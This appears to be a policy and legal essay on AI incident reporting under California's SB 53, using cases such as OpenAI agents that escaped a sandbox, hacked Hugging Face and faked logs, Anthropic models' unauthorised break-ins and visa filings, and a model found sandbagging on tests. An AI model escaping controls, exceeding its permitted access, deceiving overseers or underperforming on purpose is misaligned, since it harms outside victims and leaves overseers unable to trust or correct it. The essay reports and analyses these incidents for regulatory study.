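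The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets this exclusion broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower interpretation fits the wording better. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking within a controlled environment, and nothing suggests it wanted to see whether the agents would deceive it. Under the broad interpretation, developers would rarely have to report deception they found in testing, where they are most likely to find it.

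Finally, the episode must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet. They point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes its actions potentially more consequential, and that a break-in causing limited financial harm is far less serious than mass injury.

There is a reasonable argument on the other side. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the incident "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said it implied that the hacking abilities seen in tests carry over to real systems. But the law doesn't specify whether the risk must have increased from what the developer previously believed or from the danger the model already posed. The incident surely raised OpenAI's estimate of the risk, but it revealed the existing danger without increasing it.

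A company has a duty to report only if all three conditions apply. Suppose its lawyer gives each condition a 70% chance of applying and treats them as independent. The chance that all three apply is then about 34%, so the company could sincerely believe that each condition probably applied and still conclude that it probably had no duty to report.

The deadline makes this judgement harder. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August, about three weeks before METR and Redwood published the evidence of faked logs. OpenAI had the logs all along, but its investigators had to work through billions of agent actions. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to produce this kind of information, so a legal duty to report shouldn't depend on the developer already having it.

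OpenAI may have had a duty under EU rules to report the break-in, since the Code of Practice it signed covers serious cybersecurity breaches. But the AI Act defines serious incidents by the harm they cause, and lawyers could argue about whether a break-in of this size qualifies. Any report to the EU's AI Office would have been confidential, so the public wouldn't have learned about the incident that way.

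### What California's officials said

On 10 August, two committees of the California State Assembly held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, asked Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services whether the state had received any reports through its portal. According to the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53. He did not answer yes or no. He had already told the committees that the state's information about the recent incidents came from voluntary public disclosure.

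Snow gave no legal reasoning. Bauer-Kahan then listed the law's thresholds, including 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion in damage, but neither of them mentioned deception, the one category that might have applied. The California State Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also omits it, summarising the duty as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It is therefore unclear whether the state had considered deception. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, was more cautious, telling the committees that he couldn't give a definitive legal classification while the company was still finishing its investigation.

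A spokesperson for the office later defended the narrow trigger, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is sensible, because a state office that heard about every stolen password at an AI company could easily miss the serious cases. But at Hugging Face, an AI company's own agents had carried out the attack. Snow had told the committees that the recent incidents differed from the cyber threats he usually briefed them on because there was no human attacker and the harm reached businesses that did not know the tests were taking place.

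Requiring companies to report more kinds of events would not necessarily overwhelm the office. The EPA screens hundreds of substantial-risk reports from chemical companies every year, and only a few companies train frontier models. Arnold and Llerena add that a law can reasonably cover more events when each report is as short as California's.

Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that SB 53 left "gaping holes", because a very serious cyberattack could do less than a billion dollars of damage. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong but that the work wasn't finished. By September he was arguing that SB 1047, his earlier and tougher bill, would have covered the incident if Governor Gavin Newsom hadn't vetoed it in 2024. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, also called the veto a mistake. Newsom's office answered that the state had designed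 SB 53 to be updated as threats changed.

Wiener had an interest in being proved right, since he wrote both bills and was running for Congress. The broader trigger that New York's legislature first passed might not have settled the matter either, because it depended on evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which OpenAI could have disputed in much the same way.

### How long the companies took

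Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police is worth comparing with the Hugging Face break-in because the two companies lost time at different stages. The dates for the break-in come from OpenAI's August technical report, and the dates for the tip come from Hoefer.

| | Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Philadelphia police (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | 8 days, from 11 to 19 July | About two months, from July to late September |
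| Detection to notice of the affected party | 1 day, on 20 July | One or two weeks, in early October |
| Notice to publication | 1 day, on 21 July | About a week at most, by 9 October |
| Whole period | 10 days | 10 to 14 weeks |

In both cases, most of the delay came before the developer noticed anything. Once OpenAI detected the problem, it acted much faster than any American state law would have required. Anthropic took longer to tell the police, who criticised the overall delay.

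Hugging Face knew about the attack without OpenAI's help because its own security team had stopped the intrusion. It announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July.

The eight days in the table also don't include some earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. Another alert followed on 5 July. OpenAI took some precautions and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in began.

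None of these warnings involved harm to anyone, so they were near-misses at most, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to report near-misses. If it did, a report on the May episode would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack. A report on the June alert would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face, or on 30 June under a 72-hour deadline. Even then, the reports might not have been filed. The staff who saw the June alert didn't think it justified stopping a test, so they might not have thought it worth reporting to the state.

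### Other incidents

Anthropic disclosed its model's visa applications in October, about five months after the first was filed, which was an even longer delay than for the false tip. Hoefer explains that the model used the live State Department website when the practice copy of the form failed to load. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

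SB 53 would not have covered the visa applications or the false tip. Neither caused any known death or injury, and the model that sent the tip misled the police rather than its developer. Hoefer argues that the visa applications look like a control incident as NIST and its partner agencies define it, but the agencies published that definition a week after Anthropic's disclosure.

Anthropic had already disclosed several break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. OpenAI's announcement had prompted it to review about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests, and it found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models hadn't broken out of anything, because an outside company that ran the tests had mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the instructions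 said they had no internet access.

That review missed a batch of records. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic found them in August while compiling material for METR, which was investigating the incidents. They contained evidence of a fourth break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, about seven months earlier in January. Anthropic disclosed it in September. The company had been looking for such cases in good faith and had every reason to find them all before an outsider did, but it found this one only because it was preparing records for METR.

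In September, Reuters connected OpenAI to another incident, in which agents had hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident.

### What the companies chose to publish

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed far more than SB 53 would have required. It updated its July announcement twice within eight days, and in one update it revealed that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into accounts on four other services. Its staff described the incident at a security conference in early August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood published their own 91-page analysis.

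In July, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that a report under SB 53 would probably leave unanswered: how long OpenAI had taken to detect the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and how quickly it had warned those affected. The technical report answers all three with dates, some of which are embarrassing. Bauer-Kahan acknowledged at the hearing that OpenAI's planned report would probably be more useful than anything the state would receive under SB 53.

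Anthropic searched its records because it had read about OpenAI's incident. If OpenAI had reported the incident only in a confidential filing to the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic might not have looked, and the three organisations its models had broken into might have waited much longer for an explanation. Publication also let outside experts examine the evidence and argue about it in public.

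But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and begun reconstructing it when OpenAI got in touch, so it might have traced the agents to OpenAI anyway. The German website incident is a better guide to what happens without that pressure. The public learned of it from journalists after about four months, though one case can't show how often this happens. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that many more incidents weren't made public. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit rests on public nuisance and unfair competition law. According to IBTimes UK, the state claims that OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public but had told investigators about more than 80, some of which involved Australian government websites. No court has tested these figures, and they include events much less serious than the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI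 says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address what its models did.

KQED pointed out in July that developers such as Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI could have had similar incidents even though they hadn't announced any. By the hearing on 10 August, Meta had disclosed one too.

A company also chooses what its voluntary account covers. OpenAI set the terms of METR and Redwood's access, and the investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. Arnold and Llerena add that relying on goodwill is also unfair, because companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. The lengthy accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic are good evidence about the incidents they describe, but the public can't learn from them how many others there were.

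### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or under evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI defined such an incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a rule forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

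The request surprised people because OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53 the year before. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed Darren Kimura, the head of a company that makes AI control systems. Kimura thought the cost of extra staff and monitoring could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but he accepted that the safeguards might still be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom in 2025 that young companies often can't afford to comply with rules meant for large ones.

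Few start-ups reach SB 53's thresholds for computing power or revenue, which weakens Kimura's objection. The objection would become stronger if California lowered those thresholds.

The bigger problem with OpenAI's proposal is that it would cover too little. It fits the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly, but it would leave out the visa applications and the false tip, since neither involved getting past security to reach confidential information. It would also leave out an agent that attacked only its own developer. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents had also attacked OpenAI, reading 956 secrets, such as credentials, stored in its internal systems.

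Arnold and Llerena propose a much broader reporting rule. They want developers to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in dangerous fields, and failures of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but a report could be required without either. All the incidents described here would probably qualify. Because this rule would lead to more argument about what counts as unexpected, they also want a regulator with the power to refine it. To limit the burden on developers, they suggest allowing a simple notice during an emergency, with the details sent afterwards.

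California's legislative session was nearly over when OpenAI made its request, and the amendment doesn't appear to have passed. The legislature did pass SB 813, which requires the state, by January 2028, to certify independent organisations that can test frontier models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). That bill doesn't change the definition of a critical safety incident.

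## How is a finding judged when the developer decides?

The developer is usually the first to decide whether a finding meets the legal test for reporting. If it decides against, it is usually also the last, because nobody else knows there was anything to decide. How much freedom it has depends on five choices that lawmakers make when they write the test:

- how strong the link between the finding and harm must be
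- whose viewpoint counts, the holder's or a reasonable outsider's
- whether the judgement comes before or after the outcome
- whether each finding counts alone or together with others
- whose knowledge counts as the organisation's.

### Four tests compared

| | Criminal evidence (US) | Chemicals, section 8(e) | Securities (US) | AI incidents, California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to harm | Reasonable probability of a different result at trial | Reasonable support for concluding that a substantial risk exists | Substantial likelihood that an investor would find it important | Harm that has happened, or deception that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe |
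| Viewpoint | The prosecutor's, then a court's | A reasonable person's, with examples from EPA | A reasonable investor's | Not stated |
| Timing | Looks back from the verdict | Before anyone is harmed | When the company files or speaks | Mostly after harm |
| Alone or together | Together | Each study alone | Together with what investors already know | Each incident alone |
| Whose knowledge | Prosecutors and police | Any employee able to see why it matters | Executives, whom internal procedures must keep informed | Not stated |

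Chemical companies must report on the weakest evidence, the criminal test from *Bagley* requires stronger evidence, and AI developers can wait for the strongest. The *Bagley* test is less demanding than it sounds, because under *Kyles* an accused person doesn't have to show that an acquittal was more likely than not.

Under securities law, which governs what listed companies tell investors, a company must weigh an uncertain event's probability against its magnitude when deciding whether to disclose it, as Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) explain in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*. A 2% chance of losing $1 billion is an average loss of $20 million, which would alarm investors in a small company but might not interest those in a very large one. EPA uses similar reasoning for chemicals, but measures harm to people and the environment.

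Whether a sincere misjudgement counts as a mistake depends on whose viewpoint is used. If the test is what a reasonable investor would think, a manager who sincerely considers bad news trivial has still misjudged it if that investor would disagree. California's incident-reporting rule doesn't say whose judgement counts. A court would probably ask whether the event really was a critical safety incident, whatever the developer believed, but some of the rule's terms would be hard for an outsider to apply. Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is notoriously difficult to define, especially if it depends on what an AI agent intended.

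A test based on the outcome is easier to apply, since a developer can tell whether somebody has died, but it means the state is warned late. People who know the outcome also tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so a court reviewing a disaster may treat a faint signal as an obvious one. In securities cases, courts try to avoid this by judging a company on what it knew when it filed.

Whose knowledge counts as the developer's can decide a case. Under EPA's guidance, a chemical company has obtained information once any employee capable of appreciating its significance has it. SB 53 starts the 15-day reporting period when the developer discovers an incident, without saying whose discovery counts. Suppose an engineer dismisses an alert, as OpenAI's on-call staff did two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and a manager recognises its importance a month later. The developer could argue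 that the 15 days began only when the manager did so. It is harder to say when the developer discovered an incident if an automated monitor flagged it and nobody read the alert. A company responsible only for what its senior staff know has a reason to keep them uninformed, but making it responsible for every unread alert would give it a reason to make the monitor less sensitive.

### Honest disagreement about one result

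Suppose a developer and an outside expert examine the same test result. They agree that the result is four times as likely if the model has a certain dangerous ability as if it doesn't. But before the test, the developer thought there was a 0.5% chance that the model had the ability, and the expert thought there was a 5% chance.

Bayes' rule gives the chance that each should believe in afterwards. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by four:

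- Developer: $\frac{0.005}{0.995} \times 4 \approx 0.020$, a probability of about 2%
- Outsider: $\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 4 \approx 0.21$, a probability of about 17%

If the law requires a report once a danger is at least 10% likely, the outsider would report this result but the developer would not. Since the developer holds the result, nobody reports it, even though neither of them has lied or miscalculated. To reach 10%, the developer would need a result about 22 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, while the outsider would need one only about twice as likely.

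The developer knows the model better than anyone, so its low starting estimate may be well founded, but the estimate may also reflect what the company would like to be true. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which used to commit the company to pause if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that he said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. Still, someone under that pressure could settle on 0.5% instead of 5% without noticing that the pressure had influenced them.

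One solution is to base the duty to report on the evidence instead of the conclusion drawn from it. The law could require a report of any result that is at least three times as likely if the danger is real than if it is not. The developer and the outsider agree on that ratio, so both would report the result. The EPA similarly tells companies to report a significant increase in tumours, whatever they think it means for people.

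Most such reports would be false alarms, about 98 of every 100 by the developer's estimate and about 83 by the outsider's. A chemical report costs $5,100 on average, so 98 false alarms would cost about $500,000 at that rate. AI reports may well cost more, but that is a modest sum if the other two reports concern a model that could help someone kill thousands of people. The harder problem is that experts may also disagree about the "four times", because for most AI tests nobody knows how often a harmless model would produce the same result.

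Making the trigger depend on severity would also help. A 10% threshold is sensible for a minor fault but far too high for a mass-casualty weapon, where either 2% or 17% would justify telling someone.

### Five weak signs

A developer can also miss a danger by judging each sign separately. Suppose it starts with a 2% estimate that a model would try to escape its controls, then sees five signs over several months. Each sign multiplies the odds by 1.5, so one alone raises the estimate only to about 3%. Five employees could each review one sign, correctly conclude that the estimate is still far below 10%, and close the file.

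Together, the signs multiply the odds by $1.5^5$, or about 7.6, which raises the estimate to about 13%. The first four raise the estimate only to just over 9%, so the fifth should trigger a report even though it is no more alarming than the others.

The calculation assumes that the signs are independent, meaning that nothing except the danger itself makes them tend to occur together. If all five come from the same faulty test environment, they may be worth little more than one. A fair calculation must also include the reassuring results. If the developer ran 40 tests and each of the 35 clean ones multiplied the odds by 0.95, the estimate would be about 2.5%, close to where it started.

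Chemical companies made that kind of argument when they cited clean studies to offset one that found tumours. EPA wants companies to report each worrying study as it arrives and leave the weighing to the agency, because a company that weighs everything first gives the regulator only its conclusion. *Kyles* requires judges to consider withheld evidence as a whole, which looks like the opposite instruction, but a court has the whole record in front of it.

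California's test has neither benefit because it has no way to combine smaller incidents. The federal rule on cyberattacks against listed companies avoids part of this problem by defining an incident to include a series of related events.

### What investors learn about AI incidents

Developers' confidential reports are too new to study, but securities filings can show what companies disclose under a test based on importance. In a study published in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* in October 2026, two independent researchers, Chincholikar and Chawla, matched 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 with 21 companies listed in the United States. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and more than half involved Alphabet or Meta. The researchers then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each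 incident.

| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence only | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about that type of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

An investor reading the filings could therefore identify only 7 of the 307 incidents. Most of the seven involved large costs or legal proceedings. Zillow, for example, reported charges of about $304 million when it closed its business of buying and selling homes by algorithm, and General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content appeared, nor did any of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

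The companies mostly described AI risk as something that might happen. Only 84 of the 278 general warnings concerned both the technology and the type of harm involved in the incident. A filing that warned of privacy risks, for example, could count as related to a chatbot's privacy failure without mentioning chatbots.

The figures do not show that companies broke the law. Many of the incidents may not have mattered to investors, and no general American rule required companies to report AI incidents. The database is built from press reports, so the study doesn't cover incidents that companies kept quiet. The study also left out 243 incidents at private companies, and it didn't check earnings calls or company blogs, where companies may have disclosed some of the incidents.

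Within those limits, the result looks solid. Extending the search to 24 months made no difference. The researchers read every relevant filing for 40 randomly chosen incidents they had classified as undisclosed, and found no disclosures they had missed. The classification of legal consequences was much less reliable, since a second reader disagreed about all three cases. Companies disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 4 of the 215 least serious ones, but the sample was too small to show whether they disclosed severe incidents more often than mild ones.

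The study's main lesson for AI reporting is that the result of an importance test depends on whose interests it considers. An AI system can badly hurt someone without costing a company as large as Alphabet enough to matter to its investors. Before the study, *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, define which AI incidents are material. Its examples include systematic model failures, major service outages and errors that require a company to compensate or help many customers. Such a list would leave less to each company's judgement, but most of the examples concern harm to the business and its customers. The list might not cover an agent that breaks into a stranger's servers once, at little cost to its developer.

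### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Each company writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it will add safeguards. In February 2026, OpenAI was publicly accused of breaking a rule in its framework.

On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires, among other things, strong safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Misalignment here means a model working against its developer's intentions. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards.

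OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, had already given this explanation. It said the company had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and would clarify it in future versions. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

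The relevant table in the framework has separate columns for risks and safeguards. The risks column lists the risk that a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy could get around OpenAI's controls. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use. OpenAI's interpretation isn't absurd, because the safeguard is meant to address a risk that the table describes as depending on autonomy. But the safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy, and an employee following the table would probably have concluded that the safeguards were necessary. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, whose article gives the Midas Project's side of the dispute, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed with Calvin.

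Contract law often resolves an ambiguous term against whoever wrote it, and there is a good case for doing the same here. OpenAI wrote the rule, knew what it intended and could have clarified the wording before releasing the model. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish and justify any material change to its framework. OpenAI presented its note as explaining what the framework had always meant, so on its account there was no change to justify.

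Even on OpenAI's interpretation, the company still had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model hadn't shown it in substitute tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. In the system card, however, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. The card also contains evidence on both sides:

- In simulated network attacks, OpenAI saw results that suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
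- Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model continue making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.
- Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on tests of its abilities, though it rarely acted deceptively overall.
- Irregular, a security company, gave the model a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and it solved none of them.

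OpenAI treated the two uncertain abilities differently. It classified the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. For autonomy, it relied on not yet having evidence that the model had the ability. Under the stricter standard, OpenAI would have had to rule out long-range autonomy before dispensing with the safeguards, which is difficult without a reliable test. The difference may be justified, since the model had passed every threshold OpenAI had set for the cyber tests, while OpenAI had set none for autonomy, although their absence also benefited OpenAI.

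OpenAI was already monitoring internal use of its coding models, but the monitoring reviewed actions only after they had happened. OpenAI said in its card that this wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use. So if the safeguards requirement applied, the monitoring fell short of it by the company's own account.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no authority appears to have ruled on the dispute since. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment. The break-in showed that the danger described in the framework's risks column was realistic, but it involved other models, so it can't establish that GPT-5.3-Codex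 had long-range autonomy in February.

Outsiders could argue about this case because OpenAI had published its framework and publicly explained how it interpreted the requirement. They would have had nothing to dispute if a developer had reached the same conclusion privately under a vaguer framework.

### What good faith protects

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) protects honest disagreement by making an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The developer in the earlier example, which put the danger at 2%, would not break the law by publishing that estimate merely because an expert would have said 17%. It would still have to show that starting at 0.5% was reasonable given what it knew.

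An exception like this makes sense because estimates of AI risk are uncertain, and some will be badly wrong. If every wrong estimate could lead to a penalty, lawyers would advise developers to publish as few estimates as possible.

The good-faith exception covers only statements, though. SB 53's separate duties to follow the published framework and to report critical safety incidents have no such exception. If a court decided that the Midas Project had interpreted the framework correctly, OpenAI's claim of compliance could still be protected as an honest and reasonable reading of an unclear rule, but the company could be liable for failing to follow the framework. Likewise, a developer that sincerely misclassifies a critical safety incident and doesn't report it has still broken the law, although the state may be more lenient about the penalty.

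Prosecutors don't get even the limited protection that developers have for their statements, because *Brady* applies whether or not the prosecutor acted in good faith. A violation usually leads to a new trial rather than a fine, and the accused needs a fair trial whatever the prosecutor intended. AI reporting serves a similar purpose, since the public needs to know about a danger regardless of the developer's motives. It would make sense to require the developer to correct the record in every case and to fine it only when it was careless or dishonest.

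To decide whether a developer's judgement was reasonable, the state must also find out what the developer knew, and most of the evidence of this is in the developer's logs and internal assessments.

### Accurate results in the developer's favour

A developer can give a favourable impression without publishing anything false, by choosing the measure, the version of the model and the comparison.

A developer's choice of measure can change how serious a result looks. In the simulated network attacks for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI gave the model 16 attempts at each scenario and counted at least one success as a pass. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has about an 81% chance of passing, because $1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81$. A developer could accurately report either "10% success" or "pass". The pass is more informative about danger, since a hacker can usually try again, and OpenAI chose it even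 though it was less flattering. The model's system card also reported that outside testers had found six universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably got dangerous answers past one of the safeguards. But the card said that it showed only "a subset" of OpenAI's tests of disallowed content, and it didn't explain how OpenAI had selected them.

A developer can influence a result just as effectively by choosing which version to report. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, before it released Llama 4. The ranking let companies publish the score they liked best and withdraw the others. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be about two standard deviations too high on average. These scores measured how much users liked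 the answers, not safety, but a developer could select among safety test results in the same way.

Gallagher describes a possible example from safety testing. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini model for difficult problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its framework to run new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about them, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. It later said that further tests had confirmed the update was safe.

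Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, and Google published separate safety documentation for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, though Google doesn't appear to have confirmed this. Part of the improvement could also have come from giving the same model more time to think. Either way, for that week the public had a performance score for the new system they were using but safety results only for an older one, even if both were accurate.

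A developer can also decide that an unfavorable result doesn't count. In August 2025, xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, the company released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. This was less misleading than leaving out the score, because anyone who knew the score could compare it with the limit and judge the excuse.

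American securities law prohibits some statements that are accurate but selective. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that half-truths can break the main rule against misleading investors, but pure silence can't. SB 53's ban on misleading statements makes a similar distinction. However, the law also requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which limits how much a developer can leave unsaid once it has carried out an assessment.

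## Does a duty to disclose discourage testing and candid records?

A duty to disclose can discourage both testing and candid records. A developer that must disclose its test results has a reason to run fewer tests, and one that must describe its incidents has a reason to record less about them. How much this matters depends on what developers would reveal without a duty, and according to a well-known argument in economics, they would reveal everything.

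### Why silence might give a developer away

The argument comes from two 1981 articles about sellers who know more than their buyers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. Milgrom's salesman has several pieces of data about his product. He can withhold any of them but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer could check or because the law forbids false advertising.

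Suppose every AI developer has tested its model and got a safety score between 0 and 1, where 1 is safest and all scores are equally likely. Each developer can publish its true score or stay silent, and wants outsiders to think its model is as safe as possible.

1. At first, only developers with scores above 0.8 publish. Outsiders know that the silent ones have scores between 0 and 0.8, so they assume the average, 0.4.
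2. A developer with a score of 0.7 now looks worse than it is. So does every silent developer above 0.4, and they all publish.
3. The remaining silent developers average 0.2, so those above 0.2 publish too.
4. The average halves each time, until only a developer with the worst possible score has no reason to publish.

Economists call this unravelling. Smith gives the general reason in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford course. The best member of any silent group scores above the group's average, so that member always gains by disclosing its score.

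Lawmakers would hardly need a duty to disclose if this worked in practice, but it depends on two conditions. Milgrom's buyer can assume the worst only because he can detect that the salesman is withholding something, and the salesman must lose nothing by disclosing. If publishing causes a developer a loss of $c$, measured on the same scale as the scores, the developer at the cut-off $T$ gets $T - c$ by publishing and $T/2$ by staying silent, which are equal when $T = 2c$. A loss of 0.1 therefore keeps the worst 20% of scores hidden, and at a loss of 0.5 nobody publishes. AI developers do face such losses, since a detailed result can give away trade secrets or show attackers where a safeguard is weak.

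The argument also holds only if the audience punishes silence. A company choosing an AI model to write software has little reason to pay less for one whose developer said nothing about biological weapons, since the victims would probably be strangers. Investors and governments may care more, but the argument relies on ordinary pressure from customers, which is weak for this kind of danger.

### When outsiders can't tell whether a result exists

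Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. In his model, investors don't know whether the manager has any information. A manager with nothing to report can't prove it, so investors can't distinguish a silent manager with bad news from one with no news. Jung and Kwon (1988) extended the model in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

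The cut-off is easy to derive for the safety scores. Let $p$ be the chance that the developer has a result, and suppose it publishes any result above $x$. A silent developer is then in one of two positions:

- It has no result. The chance of this is $1-p$, and outsiders would expect a score of $1/2$.
- It has a result below $x$. The chance of this is $px$, and the average score is $x/2$.

Outsiders who can't tell these apart estimate the silent developer's score as the weighted average:

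$$\frac{(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + px\cdot\frac{x}{2}}{(1-p) + px}$$

A developer exactly at the cut-off does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so $x$ must equal this estimate. Multiplying out gives

$$\frac{px^2}{2} + (1-p)x - \frac{1-p}{2} = 0$$

and the solution between 0 and 1 is $x = \frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}$.

| Chance that the developer has a result | Results that stay hidden | Chance that a silent developer is hiding one |
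|---|---|---|
| 50% | The worst 41% | 29% |
| 90% | The worst 24% | 68% |
| 99% | The worst 9% | 90% |

When half of developers have results, a developer with a very poor score of 0.05 can stay silent and outsiders will treat it as a 0.41. About 21% of all developers hide their results in this case, compared with about 22% when nine in ten have results. Testing could therefore become much more common without reducing the number of hidden results.

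For AI, $p$ differs from test to test. Outsiders can be fairly sure that a large developer has checked whether a model it sells would help with a biological weapon. They know much less about whether it repeated the test with the safeguards removed, or ran it on a model it uses only internally. The developer can hide those results more easily because outsiders are less sure that they exist.

Smith thinks Dye's model suits drug trials better than earnings forecasts, because outsiders can't predict when trial results will arrive, whereas managers obviously know something about their company's earnings. For example, a doctor reading the journals had no way to know that most of the missing antidepressant trials had taken place.

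The percentages in the table aren't forecasts. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and that a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma found they do so more often than these models can explain. Managers may want a reputation for openness, or fear that shareholders will sue if they wait. OpenAI's long report on the Hugging Face break-in would also be hard to explain if developers cared only about looking safe today.

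### Choosing not to test

In Dye's model, chance determines whether a developer has a test result. In reality, the developer decides whether to run the test, and a duty to disclose can change that decision. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that such a duty can leave the public knowing less.

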